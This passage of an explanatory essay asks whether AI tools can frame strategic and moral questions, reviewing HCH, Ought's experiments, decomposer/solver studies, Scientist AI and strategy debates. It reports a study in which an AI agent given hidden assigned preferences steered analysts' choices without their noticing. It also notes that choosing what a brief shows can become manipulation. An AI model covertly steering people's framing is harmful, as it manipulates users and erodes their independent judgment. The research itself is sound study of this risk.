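- whether to measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs
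- whether to compare farms by adjusting their levels of output or by comparing changes over time
- whether to assess the effect for all the members or only for the enrolled farms
- whether to count every farm equally or in proportion to its production

These choices determine what question the analysis answers. If advisers persuade farmers to buy more fertiliser, for example, yield per hectare could rise while yield per dollar falls. For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that option but, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the study, was instructed to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants did not know that the agent had an assigned preference.

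Participants went along with the agent in 86 percent of the choices, where chance would give 50 percent. For the choice of how to measure success, they did so 92 percent of the time. Even when they had already taken a side and the agent argued for the other, they switched 60 percent of the time. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

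The agent also had an assigned preference about the final recommendation, but its effect was smaller (17 percentage points) and could be due to chance (p = 0.069). The earlier choices seem to have mattered more. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four choices alone predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. Because a coin set the agent's preferences and everyone had the same task, this is unusually clear evidence that the framing can decide the answer. The effect of framing is harder to isolate in the history of the bomber bases, where the facts, the options and the analysts' priorities all changed over several years.

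These results do not show that analysts will follow an agent into an error such as predicting cost instead of need. Both options were reasonable every time, so participants lost little by agreeing, and they may have had no view of their own to defend. KIberblick also reports that they were new to farming and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The agent had instructions to take a side, unlike an ordinary agent.

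The participants also had a good reason to trust the AI. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, 55 percent of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 percent of those done with AI. An agency that banned such agents to protect its analysts' independence might get worse analyses. But an agent's skill at catching coding errors doesn't show that it can judge whether a cooperative should care more about its harvest or its costs.

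Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could present the best argument for each option, or ask for the analyst's view before giving their own. In the experiment, the agent usually spoke first, and participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives in 39 percent of the choices. Even when the researchers assigned the agent no preferences, it picked the same five options in 91 percent of runs. If several teams evaluated the same programme with that agent, they would probably define success the same way, and the cooperative's board could easily mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

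## Systems that separate the decomposer from the solver

In the farming study, one agent both suggested what to measure and did the analysis, so the results can't show which job takes more ability. Some researchers give the two jobs to different people or systems, which lets them swap in a weaker decomposer or solver and see which change worsens the results more. They can also test whether a decomposer has to understand what its solvers do.

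### A tree of people who consult themselves

The purest version of the idea is a thought experiment. In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagined a person, Hugh, with a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So each answer comes from another copy of Hugh, who can question further copies, and so on. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". He hoped it would precisely define what a person would conclude after far more thought than anyone has time for, and that developers could use this definition as a standard for AI systems.

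Ought gives numbers for a similar tree. A person has 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. Each copy also has 15 minutes but works so fast that its answer seems to arrive at once. One layer of copies brings the total to about 25 hours of thinking. If every copy has 100 assistants too, the total is about 2,500 hours, and a third layer raises it to about 250,000, more than a century of full-time work, though nobody in the tree thinks for longer than 15 minutes. Since nobody can copy people, Christiano proposed training a model to imitate a person who has assistants, using copies of that model as the assistants in the next round, and repeating the process.

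Hugh understands his solvers unusually well because they are copies of him, with the same knowledge and abilities. He has difficulty thinking of good questions for them. Suppose he has to find out whether 8,051 is prime. An excellent decomposition is to ask one copy to multiply 83 by 97. The product is 8,051, so the number isn't prime, and the copy needs only school arithmetic. But Hugh couldn't have thought of that question without first finding the factors. For the tree to work, good decompositions must exist and its members must be able to find them.

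People also tend to ask better questions as they learn more, and a toy model shows how much this could matter. Suppose Hugh asks 100 questions in sequence, each drawing on everything he has learned so far, and each answer adds 10 percent to his current understanding. His understanding then grows by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. If he has to choose all 100 questions at the start, each answer adds 10 percent of his original understanding, and the factor is only 11. Ought's thought experiment lets him ask in sequence, but if he asks 100 questions in 15 minutes, he has nine seconds to read each answer and think of the next question. Nobody has measured a growth rate like this, and real understanding comes in jumps. Still, having time to revise the questions could matter more than having many helpers.

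### Delegating the choice of questions

Defenders of HCH reply that finding a decomposition need not take a flash of insight, because Hugh can delegate that step too. He can ask a copy, "What should I ask to find out whether 8,051 is prime?" The copy may remember that a number that isn't prime must have a prime factor no larger than its square root, and suggest dividing by each of the 24 primes below 90. Hugh gives one division to each of 24 copies, and one of them reports that 83 divides 8,051 exactly.

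This works in general only if choosing the questions is easier than answering the original one. Let d be the difficulty of a task, and suppose finding a good way to split it has difficulty r × d. After k rounds of delegation, the difficulty is rᵏ × d. If r is 0.8, a task ten times too hard for one person becomes manageable after 11 rounds, and the regress ends. If r is 1 or more, it never ends, because every copy passes on a question at least as hard as the one it received. For 8,051, r is low because mathematicians worked out a general method long ago. For an unsolved problem, r may be close to 1 because most of the difficulty is in finding the right questions.

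Theoretical computer science gives the pessimists some support. In one formal version of the problem, a fully specified job must be split into two successive steps with little information passing between them. Deciding whether such a split exists is NP-complete, which means roughly that a proposed split is easy to check but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

Choosing subquestions also becomes harder to delegate as the work progresses. At the start, the daughter could easily ask someone else, "What should I find out before deciding whether my father should move?" After a week of phone calls, she needs to decide what to find out next, given everything she has learned. To delegate that question, she would have to write all of it down, and the question would no longer be a small, independent task. Ought (2018) discussed a practical version of this problem. Its software had to decide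 which piece of work to show to which participant, and the group considered turning that decision into a question for the system itself, such as "Which workspace should we show next to user #312?" It expected this kind of reasoning to be "critical to the promise and challenge of factored cognition".

As a last resort, a very large tree could try enormous numbers of decompositions and keep the best, as long as someone can recognise which one is best. A model trained to imitate the tree layer by layer might get the same benefit without anyone running the whole tree. Recognising a good answer is easy when factoring 8,051, because a copy only has to notice that a division leaves no remainder. But the daughter can compare two lists of questions only by her own sense of what matters, so her choice still depends on how she framed the problem.

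### Ought's experiments with people

Ought tested how far real people could get by dividing up the work of solving a problem. In one early project, Relay, programmers took turns working on a mathematical puzzle for about ten minutes each, continuing where the last person had stopped. Some steps suited this well. In a puzzle about primes, for example, someone could write a fast test for whether a number is prime without understanding the rest of the puzzle. Mosaic, a web app, imposed more structure by having participants break questions into subquestions and pass them on.

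Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives the group's goal for the first half of that year as reaching a point where it could gather "substantial evidence on the feasibility of factored cognition". By October, Ought had changed the task so that participants evaluated arguments an expert had already broken down, instead of breaking questions down themselves. More than 60 people were working on these experiments, for over 150 hours a week. The change made the experiments more manageable, but it also gave the decomposition to someone who could see everything.

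The main published experiment (Ought, 2020) used film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, by dividing it into subclaims and supporting each one with short quotations. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations that might undermine the argument. Each judge, who had not read the review, saw one step at a time and estimated either how likely a subclaim was given the quotations or how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. At least four judges rated each step, and the system accepted a claim only if every step passed.

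The analysis covered 49 claims, 24 of them true. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With full arguments and the most favourable settings, the system accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones, so it was right about 69 percent of the time. A simpler version, in which judges saw the main claim with quotations but no subclaims, was right 65 percent of the time. Ought could not show that the extra layer of subclaims had made a real difference.

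The 69 percent figure also overstates the method's accuracy, because the researchers chose the settings after seeing the results. The settings determined how to combine the judges' ratings and how high the combined rating had to be for a step to pass. The best settings in effect rejected a step if its most sceptical judge gave it less than about a 23 percent chance. Under two other plausible settings, accuracy was 59 and 55 percent. The judges disagreed widely about the same steps, so the rule for combining their ratings strongly affected the result.

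Ought also examined nine false claims that the system accepted under one of the less favourable settings. In eight, the judges failed to notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. Like the mechanics with the shortened car diagram, they reasoned from what they were shown. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", but meant immature adults, and elsewhere mentioned that one had finished college. The second expert could answer only with short quotations, and no single short quotation made the ages clear.

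Ought concluded that the method could tell some good arguments from bad ones but was "brittle", even for arguments of only a few steps. It proposed larger trees, simpler steps and rebuttals in the second expert's own words, but had not yet tested any of these. In 2022 it released software and a tutorial for building programs from calls to language models.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether people with a narrow view can choose good subquestions, because the people who chose them had read the whole review. It does show that decomposition can fail even when the decomposer has full understanding. Some of the true claims failed because the evidence was spread over whole paragraphs. One review described a decent woman's run of small humiliations in a way that made clear the film was good, though no single sentence revealed much about its quality.

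### A small model that learned to split questions

The first result from machines counts against the framing claim. In *Divide-or-Conquer?*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested whether decomposing or solving is easier to transfer from a large language model to a small one. They used distillation, which trains the small model on the large one's outputs. The large model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the main small one was Vicuna, with 13 billion parameters. The decomposer read a problem and wrote up to three subquestions without answering them. The solver then answered the subquestions and the original question.

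The tests were school maths problems, questions about a passage of text, and trivia questions that combine two simpler ones, such as "When did the longest bridge in the world open?" The table gives scores out of 100.

| Decomposer | Solver | Maths | Passages | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | 65.1 | 55.7 | 54.4 |
| Small, no extra training | Large | 62.9 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Small, trained to decompose | Large | 67.0 | 55.2 | 52.0 |
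| Large | Small, no extra training | 28.1 | 21.3 | 32.8 |
| Large | Small, trained to solve | 49.0 | 13.4 | 31.2 |

After training, the small model decomposed about as well as the large one but remained a much worse solver. The decomposition skill also carried over to new material. In a version of the experiment that used the correct answers in training, a decomposer trained only on maths scored 51.1 on the passages, not far below the large model's 55.7, while a solver trained only on maths scored 8.0.

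The solver also influenced the result more than the decomposer did. Replacing the large decomposer with the ordinary small model lowered scores by 2 to 9 points, while replacing the large solver lowered them by 22 to 37. Decomposition did seem to help, since the large model scored only 20.3 on maths when it answered in a single stage. But part of that gain may come from working in steps, whatever the steps are.

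The decomposer did not need to be able to solve the problems itself. When Wu and colleagues tested a small trained decomposer as a solver, its maths score fell from 28.4% to 6.0%, possibly because training had made it tend to write questions instead of answers. Yet its decompositions of maths problems were as useful as GPT-3.5's.

These results fit Ruthenis's distinction between finding a decomposition and using one. Wu and colleagues suggest that decomposing is easy to teach but hard to acquire, much as a student can learn in class a theorem that took physicists years to discover. The small model learned from thousands of examples written by a larger model that already had the skill. So general ability may still be necessary at some point, but a cheap, narrow tool can then use the results. That weakens the third step of the argument about bounded tools, at least for familiar kinds of question.

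The questions were also easy to split. To find out how many field goals two teams kicked in the first half, one asks how many each team kicked and adds the answers. The untrained small model instead asked which teams had played and what the scores were, but a few examples of good subquestions would correct that. The question and the passage contain everything relevant, which may be why choosing all the subquestions in advance worked slightly better than choosing each one after seeing the last answer, contrary to what the example of Simon's architect would suggest. Choosing in advance scored 65.1 on maths, against 62.9 for choosing step by step, and 54.4 against 53.6 on trivia, where the gap is one question out of 125. It also took much less computation, because the step-by-step method processed two to four times as much text.

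### Subgoals fitted to the solver

The models in that study were broad enough to understand almost any clearly worded question. A narrower solver makes more demands on the decomposer, as Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example*, found. In programming by example, a system sees some inputs with the outputs they should produce, and has to write a program that turns one into the other. One task turns the list [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] into [14, 4]. The reference program takes three steps:

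- subtract 2 from every number, which gives [7, −1, 2, −2, −1]
- keep the positive numbers, which gives [7, 2]
- double them, which gives [14, 4]

The decomposer predicts the next intermediate list, called a subgoal, and the solver writes one line of code meant to produce it. Decomposers are usually trained to imitate the subgoals from reference programs. In this task, a decomposer trained that way predicted [7, 0, 2, 3, −1] as the first subgoal. No operation in the programming language can produce that list from the input, so the solver cannot reach it, even though three of the five numbers match the reference subgoal. Subtracting or multiplying, for instance, would have to turn one of the input's 1s into 0 and the other into −1.

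Zenkner and colleagues therefore trained the decomposer on how well the solver did with the decomposer's subgoals. They trained the solver first and then froze it so that it could not adapt. Each round of the decomposer's training went as follows.

1. The decomposer draws a subgoal at random from those it considers plausible, and also produces the one it considers most likely.
2. The frozen solver receives each subgoal in turn. The subgoal's reward, R, is higher the more probability the solver gives to the correct next line of code.
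3. The difference A = R(random subgoal) − R(most likely subgoal) shows whether the random subgoal was more useful to this solver.
4. If A is positive, training makes the random subgoal more likely in future. If A is negative, training makes it less likely.

Alongside this, the decomposer continued to learn by imitating the reference subgoals. In a run without imitation, it came to produce meaningless subgoals, and the system solved fewer than 20 percent of tasks. The table compares the two training methods, with the same solver, on two collections of list-processing tasks. Figures are percentages.

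| | Deepcoder: imitation only / with solver feedback | Lambdabeam: imitation only / with solver feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoal matches the reference | 79.2 / 31.7 | 69.9 / 33.7 |
| Solver writes the correct next line | 73.0 / 87.2 | 54.2 / 61.9 |
| Whole task solved | 66.5 / 73.6 | 58.5 / 64.9 |
| Whole task solved, longer programs | 33.3 / 40.7 | 28.5 / 32.5 |

The decomposer trained with feedback agreed less often with the reference than the imitator did, but it was more useful. The imitator's mistakes tended to be useless, while the solver could work with the other decomposer's departures from the reference. The reference subgoals were still good. When the researchers gave them to the solver, it solved 94.7 percent of the Deepcoder tasks, far more than with either decomposer. But the decomposer trained with feedback also led to solutions for some tasks on which the reference subgoals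 failed, about 63 of the 2,000 in Deepcoder and 110 of the 2,000 in Lambdabeam. Nearly all of these solutions used a different program from the reference.

As a check, a third collection used tasks that build a piece of text from left to right, so the order of the subgoals is fixed and the decomposer has little to choose. Both methods solved 94.1 percent of these tasks. The effect may also hold for language models, but the evidence is weak. In a single training run with Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, solver feedback led to 69 solutions out of 200 and further imitation led to 61, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

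So a decomposer's subgoals may have to suit what its solvers can do. The decomposer here was a small network that learned from a score, a simpler process than the paper's subtitle, "When Dividing Requires Knowing How to Conquer", suggests. What it learned was also specific to one solver, so developers would have to retrain it for another. By contrast, the small model that Wu and colleagues trained worked with several solvers, including GPT-4, without retraining. This is probably because a capable language model can interpret an awkward subquestion, while a tiny program-writer can't. If so, a system built from narrow tools needs a decomposer with more information about each tool, much as the Director of Naval Construction had to know something about gun turrets.

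### Where people put their subgoals

People seem to fit their subgoals to the way they plan, too. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, start from a person who wants to get from work to the post office, a trip they rarely make directly. It may be easier to go to a familiar café first and continue from there, even if that route is a little longer. In their theory, the value of heading for a subgoal is

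value = −(steps in the route) − (time spent working out the route),

averaged over the routes the planner might find. A good set of subgoals has a high total value over all the journeys someone might have to make.

The best subgoals depend on the search method. On a simple grid, a subgoal halfway along the path speeds up two systematic methods but slows down a planner that moves at random, because that planner would often reach the goal without passing through the halfway point. Zenkner and colleagues found much the same with their program-writing system.

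The researchers drew 30 maps, each with eight places and various connections between them. Participants made a series of journeys on one map and then answered questions such as where they would stop on the way from A to B. During a journey they could see only the connections from their current place, but the whole map appeared between journeys. The analysis included 806 people. It excluded about 15 percent of those who finished because their routes had been too inefficient, so the results describe people who had learned their map fairly well.

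Betweenness centrality, which measures how often a place lies on the shortest routes between all pairs of other places, best predicted their answers. It is a property of the whole map, so nobody can calculate it exactly from one journey, but people could have approximated it by remembering which places they passed through most. To separate the two explanations, the researchers added short extra journeys to less visited places. Centrality still predicted the answers better than the number of visits.

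This supports a modest version of the idea that a decomposer needs to see the whole. But the whole was a map of eight places, which people learned in about a quarter of an hour, and a short program can calculate centrality for any map. An overview of one task requires much less than the general understanding Fodor described. Correa and colleagues also point out that searching every decomposition for the best one takes more computing than solving the task. The search is worthwhile only when someone can reuse the result on many tasks or has a shortcut for finding it.

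### Puzzles and other questions

In all the machine experiments, someone had chosen the main question beforehand. The solver had to produce a particular list or number, and nobody needed to ask whether that was the right thing to produce. By Simon's account of what a problem solver needs before it can start, most of the framing was complete before the decomposer saw the task. The decomposer still had to work out how to reach the goal, which takes real skill, but the framing claim is mainly about choosing the goal.

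Correct answers also made the training possible. Zenkner and colleagues rewarded subgoals by how far they led the solver towards a known program. Wu and colleagues could train without correct answers, but only by copying a teacher model that already decomposed well, and their results improved on two of the three tests when they used correct answers to discard poor examples. A developer who wanted to train a decomposer on moral questions would have neither agreed answers nor a teacher whose choice of subquestions everyone accepted. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, a blog post that proposes a new test, lists the lack of agreed correct answers among the gaps in existing moral benchmarks. It adds that almost none of them test whether a model can pick out the morally relevant features of an unfamiliar situation.

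A bad decomposition of a puzzle is usually easy to notice because the program fails or the total is wrong. But if the daughter leaves her father's wishes off her list of subquestions, she still gets a sensible-looking answer about falls and fees. Ought's work with film reviews resembles her case more closely, since the only standard of truth was an expert's reading, and judges there overlooked what was missing.

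Strategic questions fall somewhere between puzzles and moral questions. The RAND team could calculate what each basing system would cost in an imagined war, so a machine could perhaps have learned which subquestions helped to predict that cost, but it could not have learned from the same calculations whether to count deaths in Britain. Many parts of a moral question are also puzzles. A small model could probably break down the question of what four nights of care a week would cost over two years, and a calculator could do the arithmetic.

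## Whether AI tools can frame strategic and moral questions

The daughter will probably type "Should my father move into a care home?" into a chat window rather than set up a decomposer and a solver. The software will then determine what the answer depends on before it gives one. Several recent plans aim to make such software good enough for important decisions while leaving those decisions to people. At some point in each plan, the software can take over choosing the questions, and this is easy to miss.

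Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a rough note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes five possible tools. The daughter would probably want the one called deep briefing. She makes a general request, and the software talks with her briefly about the decision and what matters to her. It may also read her email for background. Then it looks for precedents, identifies who has a stake, generates options, lists the main uncertainties and writes a brief that presents the trade-offs in several ways. She can expand any part or ask for a version based on different assumptions.

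Here the tool takes over the choice of subquestions right after the opening conversation. Forethought wants people to be well informed and to keep making their own decisions. The daughter would still decide, but the software would have done most of the framing. She can expand anything in the brief, but she has to think of anything missing from it herself. Forethought acknowledges that the information a real decision needs is often hard to put into words. Some of it, such as the old man's bad fortnight in hospital four years ago, is probably not in anyone's email.

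Elicit, a company that grew out of Ought, makes software for finding and summarising scientific papers and wants to extend it to decisions. Elicit's *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, based on an October 2025 talk, illustrates this with the question of what would happen if California tried to secede. An early version of the software asks the user which sources are relevant, such as Supreme Court cases, and which aspects of the outcome matter, such as legal precedents or timelines. It then writes a research plan, groups the possible outcomes and estimates their probabilities. The user can open the plan to see why the results look as they do. The user therefore approves part of the framing, but mostly by choosing among the software's suggestions, so someone who cares mainly about Californians' pensions would have to bring them up unprompted.

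The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is more concerned with safety. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he, Cohen and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that learns to explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. People can question it directly or through a separate program called a scaffold. *AI Safety* (2026) summarises the design and places all the agency in the scaffold, which receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions. The user or the scaffold chooses the main question, and a component called the Explainer suggests the subquestions.

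The physicist Anthony Aguirre has argued that developers should not build AI systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and should instead build tools that lack at least one of the three. People would choose such a tool's tasks, but how much of the framing they could leave to it would depend on which of the three it lacks.

### Three limits

"Bounded" can mean that a tool has a narrow subject, little autonomy or limited ability, and a tool can have any one of these limits without the others. A chess program has a narrow subject but can play better than any person. A weak chatbot will discuss anything, often badly. A trading program may use only price data and still trade all day without anyone's approval. Bengio and colleagues mention narrow knowledge, a restricted range of actions and a short planning horizon as separate ways to make AI agents safer. The first limits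 the subject, and the other two limit autonomy.

A tool limited to a narrow subject cannot identify considerations outside that subject. A tool with limited ability may include information about card games but fail to connect them with how long the old man is likely to thrive in a home. Both limits support the claim that a collection of bounded tools needs a decomposer with general understanding.

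Limited autonomy could stop the software from phoning care homes or emailing the brother about his spare room, but it wouldn't reduce what the software knows. A broad and capable system that only answers questions might therefore frame a problem well, unless framing requires having goals of one's own.

### Framing without goals

The Scientist AI is a useful test case because its designers want broad understanding without agency. In the version that Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe, a component called the Predictor receives a statement y and a context x, and estimates the probability that y is true. It can do this directly, or the Explainer can first propose other statements that bear on y. With one such statement, z, the calculation is

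P(y | x) = P(z | x) × P(y | x, z) + P(¬z | x) × P(y | x, ¬z)

Let y be "the old man will fall this year" and z be "his new tablets make him dizzy". If z has a 30 percent probability, and his chance of falling is 70 percent if z is true and 40 percent if z is false, his overall risk is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.49. The Explainer is a decomposer, and z is one of its subquestions.

The 2025 proposal suggests training the system to find short explanations that reduce the uncertainty of its predictions. Relevance then depends on y, much as the value of a crux depends on the main question. The Explainer needs no preference about whether the old man falls, because whether dizziness leads to falls is a question of fact. With broad enough knowledge, it could also connect the hospital stay four years ago with the chance that he will stop eating in a care home, the kind of connection Fodor thought no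 module could make. So choosing subquestions for a given main question does not seem to require goals. This is still an argument about a design, and the 2026 paper specifies one essential step, turning ordinary text into statements for training, only as a set of requirements.

The main question is harder to choose, because nothing in the Predictor makes "he will fall this year" a better statement to assess than "he will be glad he stayed at home". But someone could ask it to estimate the probability of a statement such as "after a month's thought, and knowing all the facts, the daughter would say that his wishes mattered more than his safety". A biographer can predict what a general would have cared about without sharing his ambitions, and a model without goals could in principle predict what the daughter would care about. Knowing what someone cares about may be enough to frame a question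 for them.

Somebody still has to write that statement and decide whether it is about what the daughter or her father would think, and whether that is after a month or a year in the home. These choices contain much of the value judgment, even though they look like technical details. A model could estimate the answer to each version, but the estimates would not show which version to use.

The safety argument creates a second difficulty. Bengio and colleagues want every query to have exactly one correct probability, because an AI with a hidden goal could influence events by choosing among equally correct answers. Each candidate subquestion might have a single correct score, but a person can read only a short list, and several short lists may be equally defensible, which would leave the tool with the same kind of choice. The tool could show the user the scores of 200 candidates and let her choose,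 though few people would read them all.

They also warn that asking such a system for plans of action could bring back some of the risks of agency, and an ordered list of things to find out is a plan, though a modest one. The 2026 paper puts any agency the system needs, including for creative thought, in the scaffold. If thinking of an unexpected question takes creative thought, a program with a goal will do part of the framing. The advantage of this design is that people can read the goal in the scaffold's code.

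### The argument among strategy scholars

Business scholars have been debating a similar question. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026) presents a conference debate as seven short essays. Felipe Csaszar is the most confident that AI can do strategy. He divides strategy into representing the problem, searching for options and combining judgments, and thinks that computers can extend all three. Chess programs succeeded by combining a fairly rough way of evaluating positions with an enormous search, and he expects something similar in business. Strategies are harder to evaluate than chess games because they may take years to succeed or fail, so he wants new tests, such as predicting how share prices will react when firms announce their plans.

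A system could do well on that test without framing anything, because the test supplies the question. His proposal that experts rate whole plans comes closer to testing framing, since a plan with the wrong goal should get a poor rating. He cites a study in which experienced investors, on average, preferred business plans written by a language model to those that entrepreneurs had submitted to a start-up programme.

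Teppo Felin argues that AI cannot do strategy because it learns from the past, while strategists have to formulate new problems. He writes that a language model trained on every scientific text available in 1633 would have called Galileo's theory wrong. But nearly everyone else in 1633 would have done the same, and the example concerns judging a theory, not asking a question. His better evidence is a study in which venture capitalists who adopted predictive software invested more in start-ups that resembled earlier successes, and less often in the unusual ones that became very large. But that software was made for prediction, so the study provides little evidence about how well a language model can formulate new problems when asked.

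McBride (2026), in *Mean Articulation Machines*, reaches a similar conclusion from how language models work. The models tend to produce whatever appears most often in their training data, so they are very good at expressing the typical view of a subject, but McBride judged that they could not make scientific or strategic breakthroughs. Later results in mathematics have made the scientific part of that judgment out of date. The point about typical answers may still apply to framing, however. In mathematics, a model can keep trying until it finds an unusual proof that works, because a proof checker rejects typical but wrong ones, whereas no such program can reject a typical list of questions about an 84-year-old man.

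Two of the debaters leave framing to people but see some use for the tools. Mari Sako points out that clients, unlike exams, don't supply the problem. She accepts that AI could suggest problems but thinks a firm must choose among them, partly because its advantage comes from its own way of seeing a problem. Jessica Hullman finds language models useful for spotting gaps in a vague problem definition but "surprisingly poor at noticing missing information". The two findings are compatible if a model can detect when something such definitions usually contain is missing, but not when the missing information is specific to the case. The research she cites on missing information dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

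Karim Lakhani replies that critics compare AI with an ideal strategist when they should compare it with the people who do the job. In one of his group's studies, experienced dentists failed to detect about half of the cavities they were shown. The comparison is also fair for framing. People often forget even their own objectives, so a tool could frame problems badly and still help.

The introduction to the same journal issue, also called *Can AI Do Strategy?*, arranges strategic reasoning in four levels, from forecasting a trend to inventing a new kind of business, and assigns problem framing to people at every level. This division of labour is proposed rather than experimentally established, and the introduction partly qualifies it with "at least for now". It also predicts that firms will first hand decisions to AI where they can measure performance, limit the damage from errors, state the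 goal precisely and hold somebody responsible.

Framing meets few of these conditions, so on this account firms should delegate it late. But the scheme's lowest tier of delegation is software that scans, summarises and organises information. According to the introduction, this software needs only light oversight because its errors are visible and people can correct them. People can see and correct a wrong sales figure, but a consideration missing from the summary leaves no visible error. A firm could therefore hand over much of its framing at the lowest tier without deciding to do so.

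### Who posed the research question

Research is a better source of evidence because papers often record who posed a problem and who solved it. *From Formulation to Articulation* (Tian and Narayanan, 2026) classifies recent AI-assisted results in information theory on a three-point scale.

- F-0: people supplied the problem, and the AI system looked for a solution.
- F-1: people supplied a subject or a first question, and the system proposed a change that altered the direction of the research.
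- F-2: people supplied only a broad field, and the system found a question and explained why it was new and important.

The solutions are impressive. AI systems helped refute a 2004 conjecture about sending data through networks and prove the Courtade–Kumar conjecture about how much one bit can reveal. But all 24 entries in the comparison are F-0.

Tian and Narayanan say that this describes their sample, not a limit on what AI can do. They have good reason to be cautious. Researchers give AI systems famous open problems because everyone would recognise a solution, and Tian and Narayanan wonder whether people would admit that a machine thought of their question. An F-2 rating also requires evidence of how the project began, which few papers provide.

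The scale also covers only the main question. In several of the projects, AI systems proposed intermediate steps, helped formulate lemmas (smaller results that a proof relies on) or divided a problem into ranges that they could check separately. Tian and Narayanan count this as part of solving. In task decomposition terms, people chose the main question, but the systems were already choosing subquestions.

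A study in astronomy tests AI-written questions more directly. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, had several systems write research questions about planets outside the solar system and similar objects, using papers published through 2020. For each question, a search program found the eight most similar papers from 2021 to 2026. An AI judge then decided whether those papers had answered the question, made progress on it or ignored it, and also whether they had refuted its premise.

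One system showed a language model, GPT-4.1, a sample of abstracts and prompted it for questions. Another used a program with no language model to search for two abstracts with conflicting findings about the same object, such as one that reported a gas in a planet's atmosphere and one that reported no detection of it. Either a fixed template or GPT-4.1 then turned the conflict into a question. The table gives percentages for 125 questions from each source.

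| Source of the questions | Later papers engaged with them | Later papers answered them | Later papers refuted the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template applied to random findings | 73 | 11 | 0 |
| Template applied to highly cited papers | 87 | 26 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 96 | 15 | 0 |
| Conflicts, worded by a template | 77 | 25 | 2 |
| Conflicts, worded by GPT-4.1 | 74 | 39 | 13 |

On its own, GPT-4.1 wrote questions that nearly everyone's work touched on but few papers answered. Only 5 percent of its questions named a particular object. The share that were answered was not clearly higher than for a template applied to randomly chosen findings. The same model did much better when another program had already found a conflict and it only had to word the question.

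The figures are rougher than they look. Two people who labelled a sample of the questions agreed only slightly more often than chance, scoring 0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. When Mao paired questions with papers retrieved for other questions, the judge found engagement in 20 percent of the pairs, compared with 74 percent of the correct ones. Mao therefore trusts the comparisons between systems, which held up under three judges, more than any single percentage. GPT-4.1 is also an old model. Its training data included papers from after 2020, which could have given it an unfair advantage. But the gap was similar in a smaller test with a 2024 cutoff, where later papers answered 32 percent of the conflict questions and 16 percent of the model's own.

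The measure favours questions that somebody could answer within a few years. A broad question may be more important yet remain open for decades, so GPT-4.1's questions weren't necessarily worse in every sense. The results still show that a narrow program can help find good questions if someone gives it a good rule for where to look. Mao supplied the idea that a conflict between two measurements is worth investigating, and the program applied it without understanding astronomy.

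That rule works on what people have already written down. Nobody has published conflicting measurements of how much the old man enjoys cards, so a program that searches for conflicts would produce no question about it. In August 2026 Mao also recorded a final set of 200 questions from four systems, to be scored against papers from 2027 to 2030, which no model can have had access to.

### Moral questions

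Later literature can't settle moral questions in this way. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for Forethought's newsletter, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog nevertheless thinks it about 60 percent likely that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. One reason is an analogy with evolution, which produced philosophers as a side effect of selecting people for survival and reproduction, whereas developers could aim at philosophical ability directly.

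The post describes a plan from the researcher Carl Shulman for choosing which system to trust. Developers would train several very capable systems that reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuitions or to simple theories. They would test all of them on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask moral questions of whichever did best. Bentham's Bulldog admits that good reasoning about facts may not carry over to ethics, where a flawless reasoner with the wrong starting intuitions could reach the wrong view.

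A further problem for framing is that the tests consist of questions somebody has already chosen, so the system that answers them best may not be the one that notices what a moral question leaves out. Developers could partly fix this by adding tests of question-writing, such as Mao's, but those also work only in subjects where evidence eventually becomes available.

In another plan from the post, philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, and the better systems then grade the next generation. The plan relies on the observation that people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. The same seems to hold for framing. The business students in the experiments by Bond and colleagues recognised forgotten objectives on a printed list, so a grader could probably tell which of two lists of questions was better. But a grader who sees only those two lists may overlook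 whatever is missing from both, and each later generation could then overlook it too.

A more basic doubt is that there may be no right answer. People with different values disagree about whether scientists may use pigs in medical experiments, and even people with the same values may extend them to pigs in different ways. There may be no fact that settles which extension is correct, but people still care which one an AI system uses. A very capable system would presumably know how people extend their moral concepts, but it might not reason that way without being directed to, so ability alone would not be enough. This matters less where mistakes are small or where the system can ask when it is unsure.

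The ability to frame moral questions matters a good deal when an AI tool chooses what to show people. Choosing five considerations out of fifty for a brief steers its reader, and where helping someone becomes manipulating them is a moral question. People have rough standards for how a friend or a salesman may influence them, but these may not fit software that can predict how the reader will react to every possible selection. A system that decides what goes into the brief has to apply some such standard, even if nobody has given it one.

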